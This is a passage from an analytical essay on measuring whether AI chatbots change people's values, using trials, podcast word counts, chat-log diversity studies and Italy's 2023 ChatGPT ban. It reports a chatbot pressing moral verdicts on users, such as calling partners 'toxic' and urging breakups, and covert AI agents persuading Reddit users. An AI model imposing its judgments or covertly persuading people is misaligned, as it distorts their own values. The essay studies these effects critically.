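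But the groups differed before the first conversation. In the personal group, 31.6% would have chosen AI at the start, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each, random assignment would very rarely produce a gap that large. Dropout is a more likely cause, because 1,911 people completed the first survey and only 981 remained in the final analysis. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have left the group that asked them to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but the people who stayed may also have been quicker to warm to the chatbot, which would inflate the effect.

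Whom people confide in could affect their values, even though it is not itself a value, because friends and relatives pass on their own values when they talk through a problem. If people took more of their troubles to an assistant, they would hear less of what their friends think matters and more of what the assistant emphasises.

These answers are also only stated preferences. Shi and colleagues did not observe whom participants turned to in daily life, and Fang and colleagues detected no effect of the assigned conditions on contact with other people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that, in other fields, effects on attitudes do not always match effects on behaviour. A long trial on values should therefore also record some behaviour, such as whether people volunteer, move away for work or visit their parents.

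### How small shifts could add up

Values change over years, so a claim about a society requires some extrapolation even from an eight-week experiment. We can use Kalla's figure for the arithmetic if we make the generous assumptions that it applies to a value and that the assistant always pushes the same way.

If nothing faded, each eight weeks would add another 0.034 SD. A year contains 6.5 such periods, so the total would be

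6.5 × 0.034 ≈ 0.22 SD.

Alternatively, influence might fade as it does after a single political conversation, with about 40% left after a month. Eight weeks is roughly two months, so 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the shift from one period would survive to the end of the next. By the same formula as for repeated conversations, the total would level off at

0.034 / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.04 SD.

| Length of use | Total if nothing fades | Total if 40% is left after each month |
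|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0.034 SD | 0.034 SD |
| 16 weeks | 0.068 SD | 0.039 SD |
| 1 year | 0.22 SD | 0.040 SD |
| 5 years | 1.1 SD | 0.040 SD |

Both columns depend on assumptions. The five-year figure that assumes no fading is hard to believe, since a shift of 1.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 86% of it. Steady growth over one year is more plausible.

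The exact rate of fading matters little. Researcher David Rand told AFP that about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The total would level off at about 0.045 SD at the British rate and 0.038 SD at the American rate.

How the shifts fade over time matters far more, and a single follow-up isn't enough to determine this. Suppose that 60% of every shift disappears within days and the other 40% is permanent. After eight weeks, nearly all of the 0.034 SD would be permanent, and a year of use would produce about 0.2 SD. The same one-month result is therefore compatible with a total of either 0.04 SD or about 0.2 SD.

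The experiments with single conversations don't settle whether the shifts they measure last, because the shift that Teng and colleagues measured lasted and the one that Rahman and colleagues measured did not.

Longer trials could distinguish the two cases, and lengthening a trial would help more than adding participants. After 16 weeks the two columns differ by only 0.029 SD, which would take about 19,000 people in each group to detect. After a year they differ by 0.18 SD, and about 480 people in each group would be enough if they stayed in the trial. The researchers should then remove the biased assistant and question the same people again over the following years to measure the permanent part, which is any difference that persists.

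The arithmetic also assumes that people's exposure stays constant. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest it may grow, because people who discuss personal matters with a chatbot become more willing to do so again. The second eight weeks could then add more than the first. A new model with a different leaning could reverse the trend. The starting figure is also uncertain. If the true effect of eight weeks were 0.09 SD, which Kalla's sample might not rule out, the effect after a year would be 0.6 SD without fading and about 0.11 SD with fading.

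### What trials of scattered individuals leave out

Even a perfect estimate of how a chatbot changes individuals' opinions would not measure how it changes a society's. Participants in a trial like Kalla's live mostly among people who are not in it. If one of them repeats the chatbot's argument at work, colleagues may object, and the participant may drop it. If the chatbot had made the same argument to all the colleagues, they might agree instead, and the opinion would begin to seem like common sense. Because a few companies supply most chatbots, many people may live among others who have heard the same arguments, but the trial measures the effect on people whose colleagues and friends mostly have not.

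The experiments also leave out children. The participants Shi and colleagues analysed were 40 years old on average. If basic priorities form before adulthood, as Inglehart argued, a trial of adults could show almost no effect while the technology was changing the next generation. A study of children would have to follow them for years, because a ten-year-old's answers about achievement poorly predict that person's priorities at 25.

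Schools, newspapers and employers also respond to AI. Suppose teachers replace essay homework with spoken arguments in class because of AI, and this makes pupils value independent thought more, by 0.05 SD. Pupils with and without a chatbot sit in the same classroom, so both groups move by 0.05 SD. The trial's estimate is the difference between the groups, which is zero, although AI caused the whole change.

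Some of these omissions could instead make the estimate too large. Journalists might discover an assistant's leaning and make its users suspicious of it. Parents who dislike what a chatbot tells their children might press the opposite values on them harder. A trial with a few thousand scattered users would provoke neither reaction.

### Assigning whole schools or towns

Researchers can capture some of these effects by randomly assigning groups instead of individuals. For example, a ministry might choose 100 of 200 schools by lottery and give every pupil in them an AI assistant. The difference between the two sets of schools would then include the effects of pupils influencing their classmates, teachers changing their lessons, and everyone in a class consulting the same assistant.

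A more elaborate version varies the share of people who are offered the assistant. Researchers might offer it to nobody in some towns, to 20% of residents in others and to 80% in the rest, choosing both the towns and the residents by lottery. The invented results below show the average shift in a value compared with the towns with no offers.

| Share offered the assistant | Shift among those offered it | Shift among everyone else | Shift in the whole town |
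|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 SD | 0.00 SD | 0.008 SD |
| 80% | 0.09 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.082 SD |

Within each town, people who received the offer moved 0.04 SD further than those who did not. An ordinary trial would report that figure in both places and miss the assistant's influence spreading between residents, which only a comparison between towns reveals. Because of that spread, the towns where most people had the assistant moved by 0.082 SD, about twice as much.

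Assigning whole schools to groups greatly reduces precision because pupils at one school resemble each other, so the design effect that applies to neighbours in a survey applies here too. With 300 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.05 between schoolmates' answers, the design effect is about 16, and a school provides as much information as 19 pupils chosen independently. Detecting a shift of 0.10 SD would take about 83 schools in each group, and detecting 0.034 SD would take more than 700.

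Questioning more pupils in each school barely helps, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the number of schools needed from 83 to 78. Measuring values before the trial helps much more. If a school's average before the trial correlates at 0.8 with its average afterwards, about 30 schools per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.10 SD.

A trial with one town in each group would be close to worthless, however many residents answered the survey. If a large factory closed in one of the towns, researchers could mistake the closure's effect on how much people value security for an effect of AI.

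The trial would still miss some influences. Pupils in the comparison schools have phones, and many will use chatbots at home, so the trial would measure only the effect of adding a school assistant to ordinary use. National newspapers, university entrance requirements and the job market would affect both groups. Randomizing towns instead of schools would capture more of these influences, and randomizing countries would capture more still, but nobody can assign AI to countries by lottery.

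Time is another problem, because a government that believes in an educational tool will not withhold it from half its schools for ten years. It might agree to introduce the tool to schools in random order, which is fair and gives a good comparison while some schools are waiting. But once the last school has joined, no unexposed group is left, and the slower effects on values may only be starting to appear. Researchers could still compare pupils who started at 11 with those who started at 14, and follow both into adulthood.

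Consent is also harder to obtain for a group than for an individual. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses a field experiment in which covert AI agents tried to persuade members of a Reddit community. The experiment ended early after an ethical backlash. A town-wide trial with a secretly biased assistant would raise the same objection on a larger scale. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. The assistant's hidden bias is closer to manipulation.

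Researchers could avoid the deception by openly assigning schools to different assistants that are already on the market. This would show whether the choice of assistant affects pupils' values, which a ministry might want to know before buying one for the entire country. It would not measure the effect of using AI at all, because every school would have an assistant.

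## Traces of AI influence in chat logs, writing and speech

Trials take volunteers, money and years, but researchers can also study the records people already leave behind. Podcast hosts publish their conversations, scientists publish articles, and AI companies store what their users type. People didn't make these records to please an interviewer. The records are also dated, and many go back well before 2022, so they give researchers a baseline that a survey started today would lack.

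Traces of AI influence in chat logs, writing and speech may not show a change in values, because people can change their words without changing their values. A man who mentions his family more often may have come to value it more, or he may be going through a divorce. In popular American podcasts on science and technology, the verb "align" became over a third more common after ChatGPT's release. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) suggest in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* that this may reflect the growing discussion of how to align AI with human values. If so, people were talking about values more, but the increase doesn't show which values they held.

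### From written words to spoken ones

The clearest traces so far are single words. Early versions of ChatGPT overused "delve", "meticulous" and "underscore", which then spread through scientific writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that "underscores" appeared in 0.8% of articles from the journal publisher MDPI in 2021 and in 22.8% in 2025. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on the excess use of such words, that language models processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to PubMed, a biomedical database, in 2024. The pattern extends beyond English and beyond science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that words AI overuses became more common in news writing, while matched comparison words did not.

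Written text is poor evidence about the writer, though, because a scientist who asks a chatbot to polish an abstract publishes the chatbot's vocabulary without adopting it. Speech is better evidence. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words such as "significant" had become more frequent in talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in abstracts. But conference speakers often read from notes, which a chatbot may also have written.

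In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for unscripted speech. They have since extended their data to April 2026. They kept podcast episodes with at least two speakers who took turns, then removed scripted dialogue using a program trained to recognise spontaneous speech. That left 824,634 episodes. They transcribed all of them with the same software because YouTube's own transcripts showed a sudden rise in "um" around May 2020. YouTube had probably changed its transcription model, and the rise could have been mistaken for people hesitating more.

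To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the team had OpenAI's models polish texts people had written before its release, including scientific abstracts, emails and school essays. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the polished versions than in the originals. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models.

They then needed to know how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a weighted average of comparison words chosen because it tracked "delve" closely before the release:

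expected use of "delve" = w₁ × use of word 1 + w₂ × use of word 2 + …

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose that "delve" used to appear in 4% of episodes, and that a mixture of 60% of one word (in 5% of episodes) and 40% of another (in 2.5%) matched it month by month. If the first word later rises to 5.5% and the second stays at 2.5%, the counterfactual figure for "delve" is 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4.3%. If "delve" actually appears in 6.2% of episodes, it is 44% above that figure. The comparison words had to be words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The closest synonyms were unsuitable because a speaker who starts using "delve" may stop using "explore".

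Yakura and colleagues found the 44% in this example for science and technology podcasts, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%, but the rise did not last.

| Podcasts | Use of "delve" compared with its synthetic control, 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | In the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
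| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The use of "delve" began to fall around the time when OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free, and when people in the press and on social media were making fun of the word as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues think that speakers started to avoid it. The use of other ChatGPT favourites, such as "boast" and "meticulous", has stayed elevated. A researcher with one sample from 2022 and another from 2026 would have concluded that ChatGPT made people say "delve" less. A survey conducted in a country every five years could miss a rise and fall in people's values in the same way.

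Other words spread as "delve" did. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls. But "underscore", which had spread quickly in journal articles, became less common in speech. That contrast suggests much of the change in writing came from ChatGPT's output rather than the writers' own vocabulary.

In a smaller study, Anderson and colleagues compared podcast speech from 2019–2021 and 2023–2025, using 22 million words from 17 podcasts. They tracked 20 marker words, which AI is known to overuse, and 87 of their synonyms. On average, the marker words rose by about 23% and the synonyms by about 3%, so the marker words rose roughly 19% relative to the synonyms. The results for individual words were much less clear. "Delve" rose by 47%, but from only about 30 uses to 50, which could be chance, and "realm", another word AI supposedly overuses, fell.

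### Could something else explain it?

Anderson and colleagues point out that many of the marker words were becoming more common before 2022, so ChatGPT may have picked up an existing trend and accelerated it. A synthetic control partly addresses this objection because it is built to match each word's earlier trend. Yakura and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough that the following 18 months ended before ChatGPT came out. Use of the favoured words did not accelerate after any of these dates.

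The speakers may have changed instead. Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after, but the relative lengths of the episodes changed. Lex Fridman's interviews supplied about 21% of the words in the first period and 31% in the second, so his and his guests' habits count for more in the later figures. The larger study is less exposed to this problem, since its result for "delve" barely changed when the researchers left out the podcasts that used the word most.

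An experiment by Yakura and colleagues supports the idea that people pick up words directly from a chatbot. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment took one session, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

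This is good evidence that AI changed how some people speak. The evidence is about podcast hosts and their guests, who talk for a living. At least those in science and technology were probably early users of chatbots. Sports podcasts showed no rise in "delve".

### Why a word is easier to trace than a value

Researchers can trace the rise of "delve" to ChatGPT because they could measure the model's habit separately from any change in the public, and because the habit is arbitrary. No war, recession or change of government would make people say "meticulous" more often. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes evidence that the overuse comes from a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, so it originates inside the AI companies. In *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026), the sudden rises in style words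 far exceed the largest rises in subject words, many of which belong to the biggest new topics of the past 25 years. New topics can explain the rises in subject words, but they don't explain why engineers suddenly use "delve" more.

Changes in values are hard to trace to AI, partly because they can have other causes. A growing concern for security after 2022, for example, could come from war or inflation. Researchers also seldom state in advance which values they expect AI to strengthen. Without such a prediction, they could attribute a rise in the value people place on achievement to chatbots that encourage ambition, or a fall to chatbots that do people's work for them.

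There are also far more words than values. If each of the 36 most favoured words had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 28 or more would rise by chance about once in 1,700 tries. Schwartz's circle has only two main oppositions, so a researcher who predicted the direction of change on both would be right by luck one time in four.

The spread of these words shows that a model's habits can reach people who never chose to adopt them. That makes it more plausible that values could spread in a similar way. But putting one's career ahead of one's parents involves sacrifice and conflicts with other beliefs, unlike using the word "boast".

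### Did chatbot users' concerns become less varied?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing for value change in chat logs. Companies train models on what people write, people then take up ideas from the models, and the next models learn from those people. Qiu and colleagues modelled this loop formally and suspected that it makes a population's ideas less varied. They looked for this loss of variety in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the site's users agreed to the recording, which ran from April 2023 to May 2024. Qiu and colleagues' version has about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users.

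The researchers had an AI model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "ritual". A clustering program then arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broad families nearer the root. For the main analysis, they kept the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Their measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are on the tree. Let T be the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in the smallest branch that contains both. Then

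diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log(T).

For example, a tree might contain 10,000 concepts. If two random concepts usually have nothing in common, the smallest branch containing both is the whole tree, so T/B is 1 and diversity is 1. If every pair falls within a branch of 100 concepts, T/B is 100 and diversity is 0.5. If everyone mentions the same concept, diversity is 0.

Because the formula averages T/B, a few very similar pairs can dominate the result. Suppose the concepts are completely unrelated, except that one in ten mentions is of the same election. Then one pair in a hundred is identical, with a T/B of 10,000. The average rises from 1 to about 101, and diversity drops from 1 to 0.5. So a single news event could look like a large loss of variety.

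The measure also records the topics people discuss, not their opinions. Two users who ask about abortion from opposite sides count as identical. A town that argued about only one subject could score low on diversity even if its values were as divided as ever.

To connect a loss of diversity with AI, Qiu and colleagues used the dates on which the website replaced one version of a model with the next, usually some time after OpenAI had released it. Their method, a regression kink design, looks for a change of slope at the cut-off instead of a jump. In its simplest form, with time counted from the switch,

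before: diversity = a + b × time

after: diversity = a + (b + k) × time.

If diversity was falling by 0.001 a week before the switch and by 0.004 a week after it, k is −0.003. Most other influences, such as changes in the public's interests, should alter the slope gradually, so a sudden change on the day of the switch suggests that the new version caused it.

The team tested three switches, one to a new version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0125-preview) and two to new versions of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo (0613 and 0125). On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three. The results for the first two were fairly consistent across other measures of variety, but those for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 were ambiguous, and one measure turned upwards.

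The trends over the whole period were mixed too. Among concepts related to morality, politics and religion, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but the researchers thought this would not explain such a large difference on these subjects. If AI reliably narrowed people's concerns, diversity should have fallen with both models.

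### Different people or changed people

Messages may become less varied because different people are writing them. If students with wide interests leave the site in spring and programmers replace them, diversity falls even though no individual has changed. This is generational replacement again, but on a website it can take weeks instead of decades. A new version of the chatbot can also attract or repel users on the day it appears, so even a sharp bend in the trend at that point doesn't rule out a change in who is using the site.

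Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried to reduce it by following the same individuals. Among 181 of the site's heaviest users, diversity on the main measure fell after version changes, though chance alone would produce so large a difference 7% of the time. All six versions of this analysis found a decline, but only two were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

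Later work on similar logs gives more reason to suspect a changing mix of users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed individual users in a larger edition of WildChat and in Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Individuals' habits barely changed, while the population drifted towards the behaviour of its most active users. The two sites also had markedly different users, so results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. Qiu and colleagues describe their data as free from self-selection, which is hard to accept because the site's visitors chose to use it and agreed to be recorded.

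Where the site replaced one model and kept another, a better study could compare users of the replaced model with users of the unchanged one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could randomise what their users see, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers. Either experiment would remove most of the doubt about the cause, but variety of topics would still not be a measure of values.

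### Value judgments in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied its users' value judgments more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define values much as Schwartz does, and call a value judgment distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. In Anthropic's example, someone deciding whether to leave a job talks with Claude and then gives weight to titles or pay, even though they care more about creative fulfilment.

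The researchers measured the potential for distortion rather than distortion itself, because a transcript doesn't show what someone's values were beforehand. They say this potential arises when users hand moral judgments over to the AI. They rate it as mild if a user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion, moderate if the user regularly asks it to decide who is right or wrong, and severe if the user systematically relies on it for moral judgment.

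Anthropic reports severe cases in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones in about 1 in 210 and mild ones in about 1 in 70. Many involved romantic relationships. Claude would call a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and tell the user to leave, and the user would accept this judgment. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user returning to express regret, but found none for value judgments in the December sample. They warn that this is only weak evidence that none occurred, because people may regret a decision without telling the chatbot or never notice that their judgment has shifted.

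Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one to rate the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. If 1,000 of 210,000 conversations were truly moderate and 100 truly severe, a model that rated a tenth of the moderate ones as severe would double the count of severe cases, yet those ratings would still be within one level of the human's.

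The study also has a conflict of interest, because a developer was measuring the harm done by its own product. The company published an unflattering result, along with its grading instructions so that others can repeat the analysis on other chatbots, but outsiders can't check the conversations. Shared bias may be the bigger problem. If Claude treats one of its own leanings as common sense, a Claude model asked to find imposed values may overlook it.

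Even a perfect grader would miss some influence, because Anthropic's criteria assign no distortion potential to a conversation in which the AI offers several perspectives and imposes no judgment. Conversations of that kind briefly shifted people's priorities in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. The figure of 1 in 2,100 therefore measures how often people hand over their moral judgment, but it is poor evidence of how often a chatbot changes that judgment.

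The figure is also a share of conversations, not people. Someone who has five conversations a week has about 260 a year. If severe cases occurred at random, about 12% of such users would have at least one in a year. But the same people probably account for many of the cases, which would mean that fewer users are affected, and each of them more strongly. This concentration matters a good deal for a society's values, but a sample of separate conversations can't show it.

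Sharma and colleagues had no long record of ordinary conversations, so they looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. From late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions became more common in these conversations, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after the release of two new Claude models. The researchers do not attribute the increase to the new models. It built up over several months, and different people may have been leaving ratings by the end. Users rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average, which is another reason not to judge AI's influence by user satisfaction.

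### What would make a trace count as evidence about values

Researchers could reuse the methods that worked for "delve", starting by predicting the direction of change. Suppose a company plans to replace its model in March. In February, researchers give 500 dilemmas like the job offer to the old and new versions and find that the new one favours security over achievement more often. They publish a prediction that users will also shift towards security. If users then shift towards achievement, the researchers can't claim to have expected it.

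Researchers can compare users' messages before and after the release, with users of a rival assistant as the comparison group. They should follow the same individuals, so that newcomers don't distort the result, and analyse only the first message of each conversation, before the chatbot has replied, because people can reuse a chatbot's words without adopting its priorities. Several releases would be better than one, particularly if some moved the model in the opposite direction. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the use of words typical of AI rises and falls in scientific writing as the models develop. If users' priorities also shifted back and forth with the models' leanings, a slow trend such as an ageing population could hardly be the cause.

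The remaining step is to compare what people write with what they do. Users who write more about security may only be describing their worries. If they also turn down risky jobs more often or save more than similar users of the rival assistant, a change in priorities becomes a much better explanation. Researchers could link chat logs to employment or bank records with users' consent, though those who consent are unlikely to be typical.

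The Brazilian television study had evidence of both exposure and behaviour. Babies' names, an arbitrary detail like the word "delve", showed that the novelas had reached people, and births showed what those people did. Marker words could similarly show which communities had absorbed more from an AI model, and researchers could then check whether choices there changed in the predicted direction. The best time to do this was probably 2023, when most users had the same model with the same odd vocabulary. People now use models from several companies, GPT-5 uses "delve" much less, and speakers who recognise an AI word may avoid it even if they use a chatbot every day.

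## Comparing populations with and without AI

Increased use of words like "delve" can show that a community has picked up something from AI. To estimate how far AI has changed the community's values, researchers also need to compare it with a population that started using AI later or uses it less. Italy seemed to offer such a comparison for four weeks in 2023, when ChatGPT was blocked there.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

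On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for four days after finding a fault that had let some users see other people's chat histories. Italy's data protection authority then ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March. It restored the service there on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

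Italy's block on ChatGPT is close to an ideal natural experiment. It covered the whole country and was imposed because of privacy law, not because of how Italians worked or what they valued. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) add in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the press had given no warning, so people could not prepare.

Programmers were the easiest group to study because GitHub, a website where they store and share code, records what they do. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. They counted each person's new projects, code changes and proposed changes, then used difference-in-differences to compare Italy with the other two countries. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and did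 not change significantly among more experienced users.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the last four working days of March, before the ban, and the first four of April. Overall output did not change significantly, but less experienced users produced more. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

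Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the shorter study's covering only a few days, which they argue is too short to show how software projects develop. But their week-by-week results show a drop of about 8% in the first week of the ban, which includes the days on which the other team found no overall change. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined novices differently. The shorter study counts anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as "less experienced", which is roughly half the sample. The teams also measured output differently, one by the number of actions and the other mainly by whether a person did anything that day. It isn't clear which of these choices matters most.

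The weekly figures are also uneven. After the first week, the drop shrank to 3% and then to under 1%, before returning to 7% in the fourth week. That week contained a national holiday on a Tuesday, when many Italians probably took the Monday off as well. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for official working days, which would not capture the extra day off. (Portugal has a holiday on the same date, but France does not.)

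The paper also reports that programmers in Italy reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more after the ban than before it. This comparison can't isolate the effect of access to ChatGPT, which the paper credits for the increase, because Italians had access in both periods. During the ban, when they had no access, this activity barely changed. The later increase may be a rebound or a coincidence.

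*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the shorter study, shows how much the result depends on the choice of outcome. Its headline result was that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. Output here meant the daily chance that a programmer would publish a finished version of some software, which fell from about 2.4% to half that, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The total number of actions did not fall significantly. The 2024 paper replaces this version.

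### What the ban did to share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how much investors thought ChatGPT was worth to companies. They rated each firm's exposure by how much of its workers' labour ChatGPT could do or assist with, and matched Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed Italian firms underperformed by around 9%. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

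A 9% loss in share value is too large to be explained by one month without a chatbot. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of its current profits, a month's profit is 1/180 of their value, or about 0.6%, so even a firm that earned nothing in April should have lost less than 1%. The shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had begun to worry about future regulation, which would fit both facts. If so, the ban changed share prices by changing expectations, and the 9% is a poor measure of what ChatGPT did for the firms that month.

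The version published two years later, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses instead on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the 9%. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same company. This comparison is stronger because any news about the company reached both groups. A study of values could similarly compare people who share an employer or a family when only some of them have access to an AI assistant.

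### How Italians got round the block

Anyone in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. To estimate how many more Italians looked for a VPN, Kreitmeir and Raschky built a synthetic control for Italy from other EU countries, as Yakura and colleagues built one for "delve" from other words. Kreitmeir and Raschky's version is more flexible than a weighted average. It first estimates the ups and downs the other countries shared, then how strongly Italy followed each of them.

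On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 points above the synthetic control. These points are on an index that Google scales to each country's own search history, not a percentage of all searches. The average gap over the week was 20.6 points. Searches don't show whether people got around the ban, so the researchers also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The number of people using its "bridges", entry points that are hard to block, rose by between 9% and 10%.

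If some people keep their access during a ban, the average change in output understates the effect of losing access. For example, if a quarter of ChatGPT's users get around the block and the rest produce 8% less, average output falls by only 6%. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound. But setting up a VPN takes time, and in their 2023 paper they attributed the drop in output to that lost time. A ban can therefore reduce output even among people for whom ChatGPT was useless, so the estimate could be too low or too high.

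Researchers also disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available in Italy, and give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard, so Bonabi and colleagues are probably right. Both teams of programming researchers say that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, kept working, so Italians had lost access to one chatbot but still had some AI.

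### Why a month tells us nothing about values

No study appears to have measured how the ChatGPT ban affected Italians' values. The closest is *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024), which analysed 15,005 Italian posts on X that mentioned ChatGPT together with a word such as "privacy" or "block". A program classed 34% of the posts as negative in the week before the ban, 61% during it and 36% in the week after. The researchers also read a random sample of 750 posts. Of the 152 that argued for or against the ban, 100 were against it. Twenty-five called it undemocratic or an attack on personal freedom.

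These posts express attitudes to a regulator's decision, and the people posting in April were not necessarily those who had posted in March. But the posts also show a problem for any study of values, because a ban both takes away a chatbot and starts an argument about freedom and the state. If Italians had rated self-direction more highly in April 2023, that argument could have been the reason.

A month is long enough to study output because any effect would be immediate. A programmer who relied on ChatGPT on Friday has to work without it on Monday, and the change shows up in GitHub's records. Losing access doesn't immediately reverse a change in values. Someone who has come to care more about achievement after months of a chatbot's advice will still care about it when the chatbot is gone, just as users of X who turned off the algorithm kept following the accounts they had found through it.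 The ban could only have prevented whatever further influence ChatGPT would have had in those four weeks.

That influence would have been tiny. Kalla's figure of 0.034 SD for eight weeks suggests about 0.017 SD for four. If one Italian in ten used ChatGPT at the time, the national average would have differed by 0.0017 SD. Detecting that with fresh samples before and after, in Italy and a comparison country, would take about

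4 × (2.8/0.0017)² ≈ 11 million people in each sample.

Survey timing was another obstacle. GitHub and the stock exchange were already recording data when the ban began, but a survey of values that runs every two years would have been collecting responses during those four weeks only by chance.

### Two countries with different amounts of AI

A longer-lasting difference between countries would be more useful. Suppose that two countries both score 5.0 for achievement in 2021, before chatbots. Five years later, country A scores 5.6 and country B 5.4. The difference-in-differences is

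(5.6 − 5.0) − (5.4 − 5.0) = 0.2.

This isn't the effect of AI on country A, because people in B use AI too. Say that 60% of people use it in A and 30% in B. Let u be the average effect on a user, and assume that without AI both countries would have changed by the same amount, called the trend:

A: trend + 0.6 × u = 0.6

B: trend + 0.3 × u = 0.4

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3 × u = 0.2, so u is about 0.67 points per user. The trend is then 0.2 points. AI caused 0.4 of the 0.6-point rise in country A, twice the difference-in-differences estimate.

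The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about trends. If achievement would have risen 0.1 points more in A than in B anyway, perhaps because A's economy was growing faster, only 0.1 points of the difference could be due to AI, and u falls to 0.33. Dividing by 0.3 also more than triples every error in the comparison, including sampling error. With 1,500 people in each of the four surveys and an SD of 1 point, the margin of error is about 0.1 on the 0.2 difference and about 0.34 on the effect per user.

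If users in each country influence the people around them, and that influence grows in proportion to the number of users, the 0.67 combines the effect on users with the effect they have on others. It no longer measures the effect on a user alone, but the estimate of 0.4 for country A still holds. Spillovers from one country to the other are a bigger problem. If people in B watch A's films and read A's websites, some of A's change will reach B, and the comparison will understate the effect in both countries.

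A synthetic control could replace country B with a mixture of countries that tracked A more closely in the past. Kreitmeir and Raschky could build theirs from 15 working days of data before the ban, but the European Social Survey provides only about ten measurements from before ChatGPT, each with sampling error. With twenty countries to choose from and only ten points to match, some mixture will fit A's past almost perfectly by chance, so a good fit would not make the mixture a reliable guide to the future.

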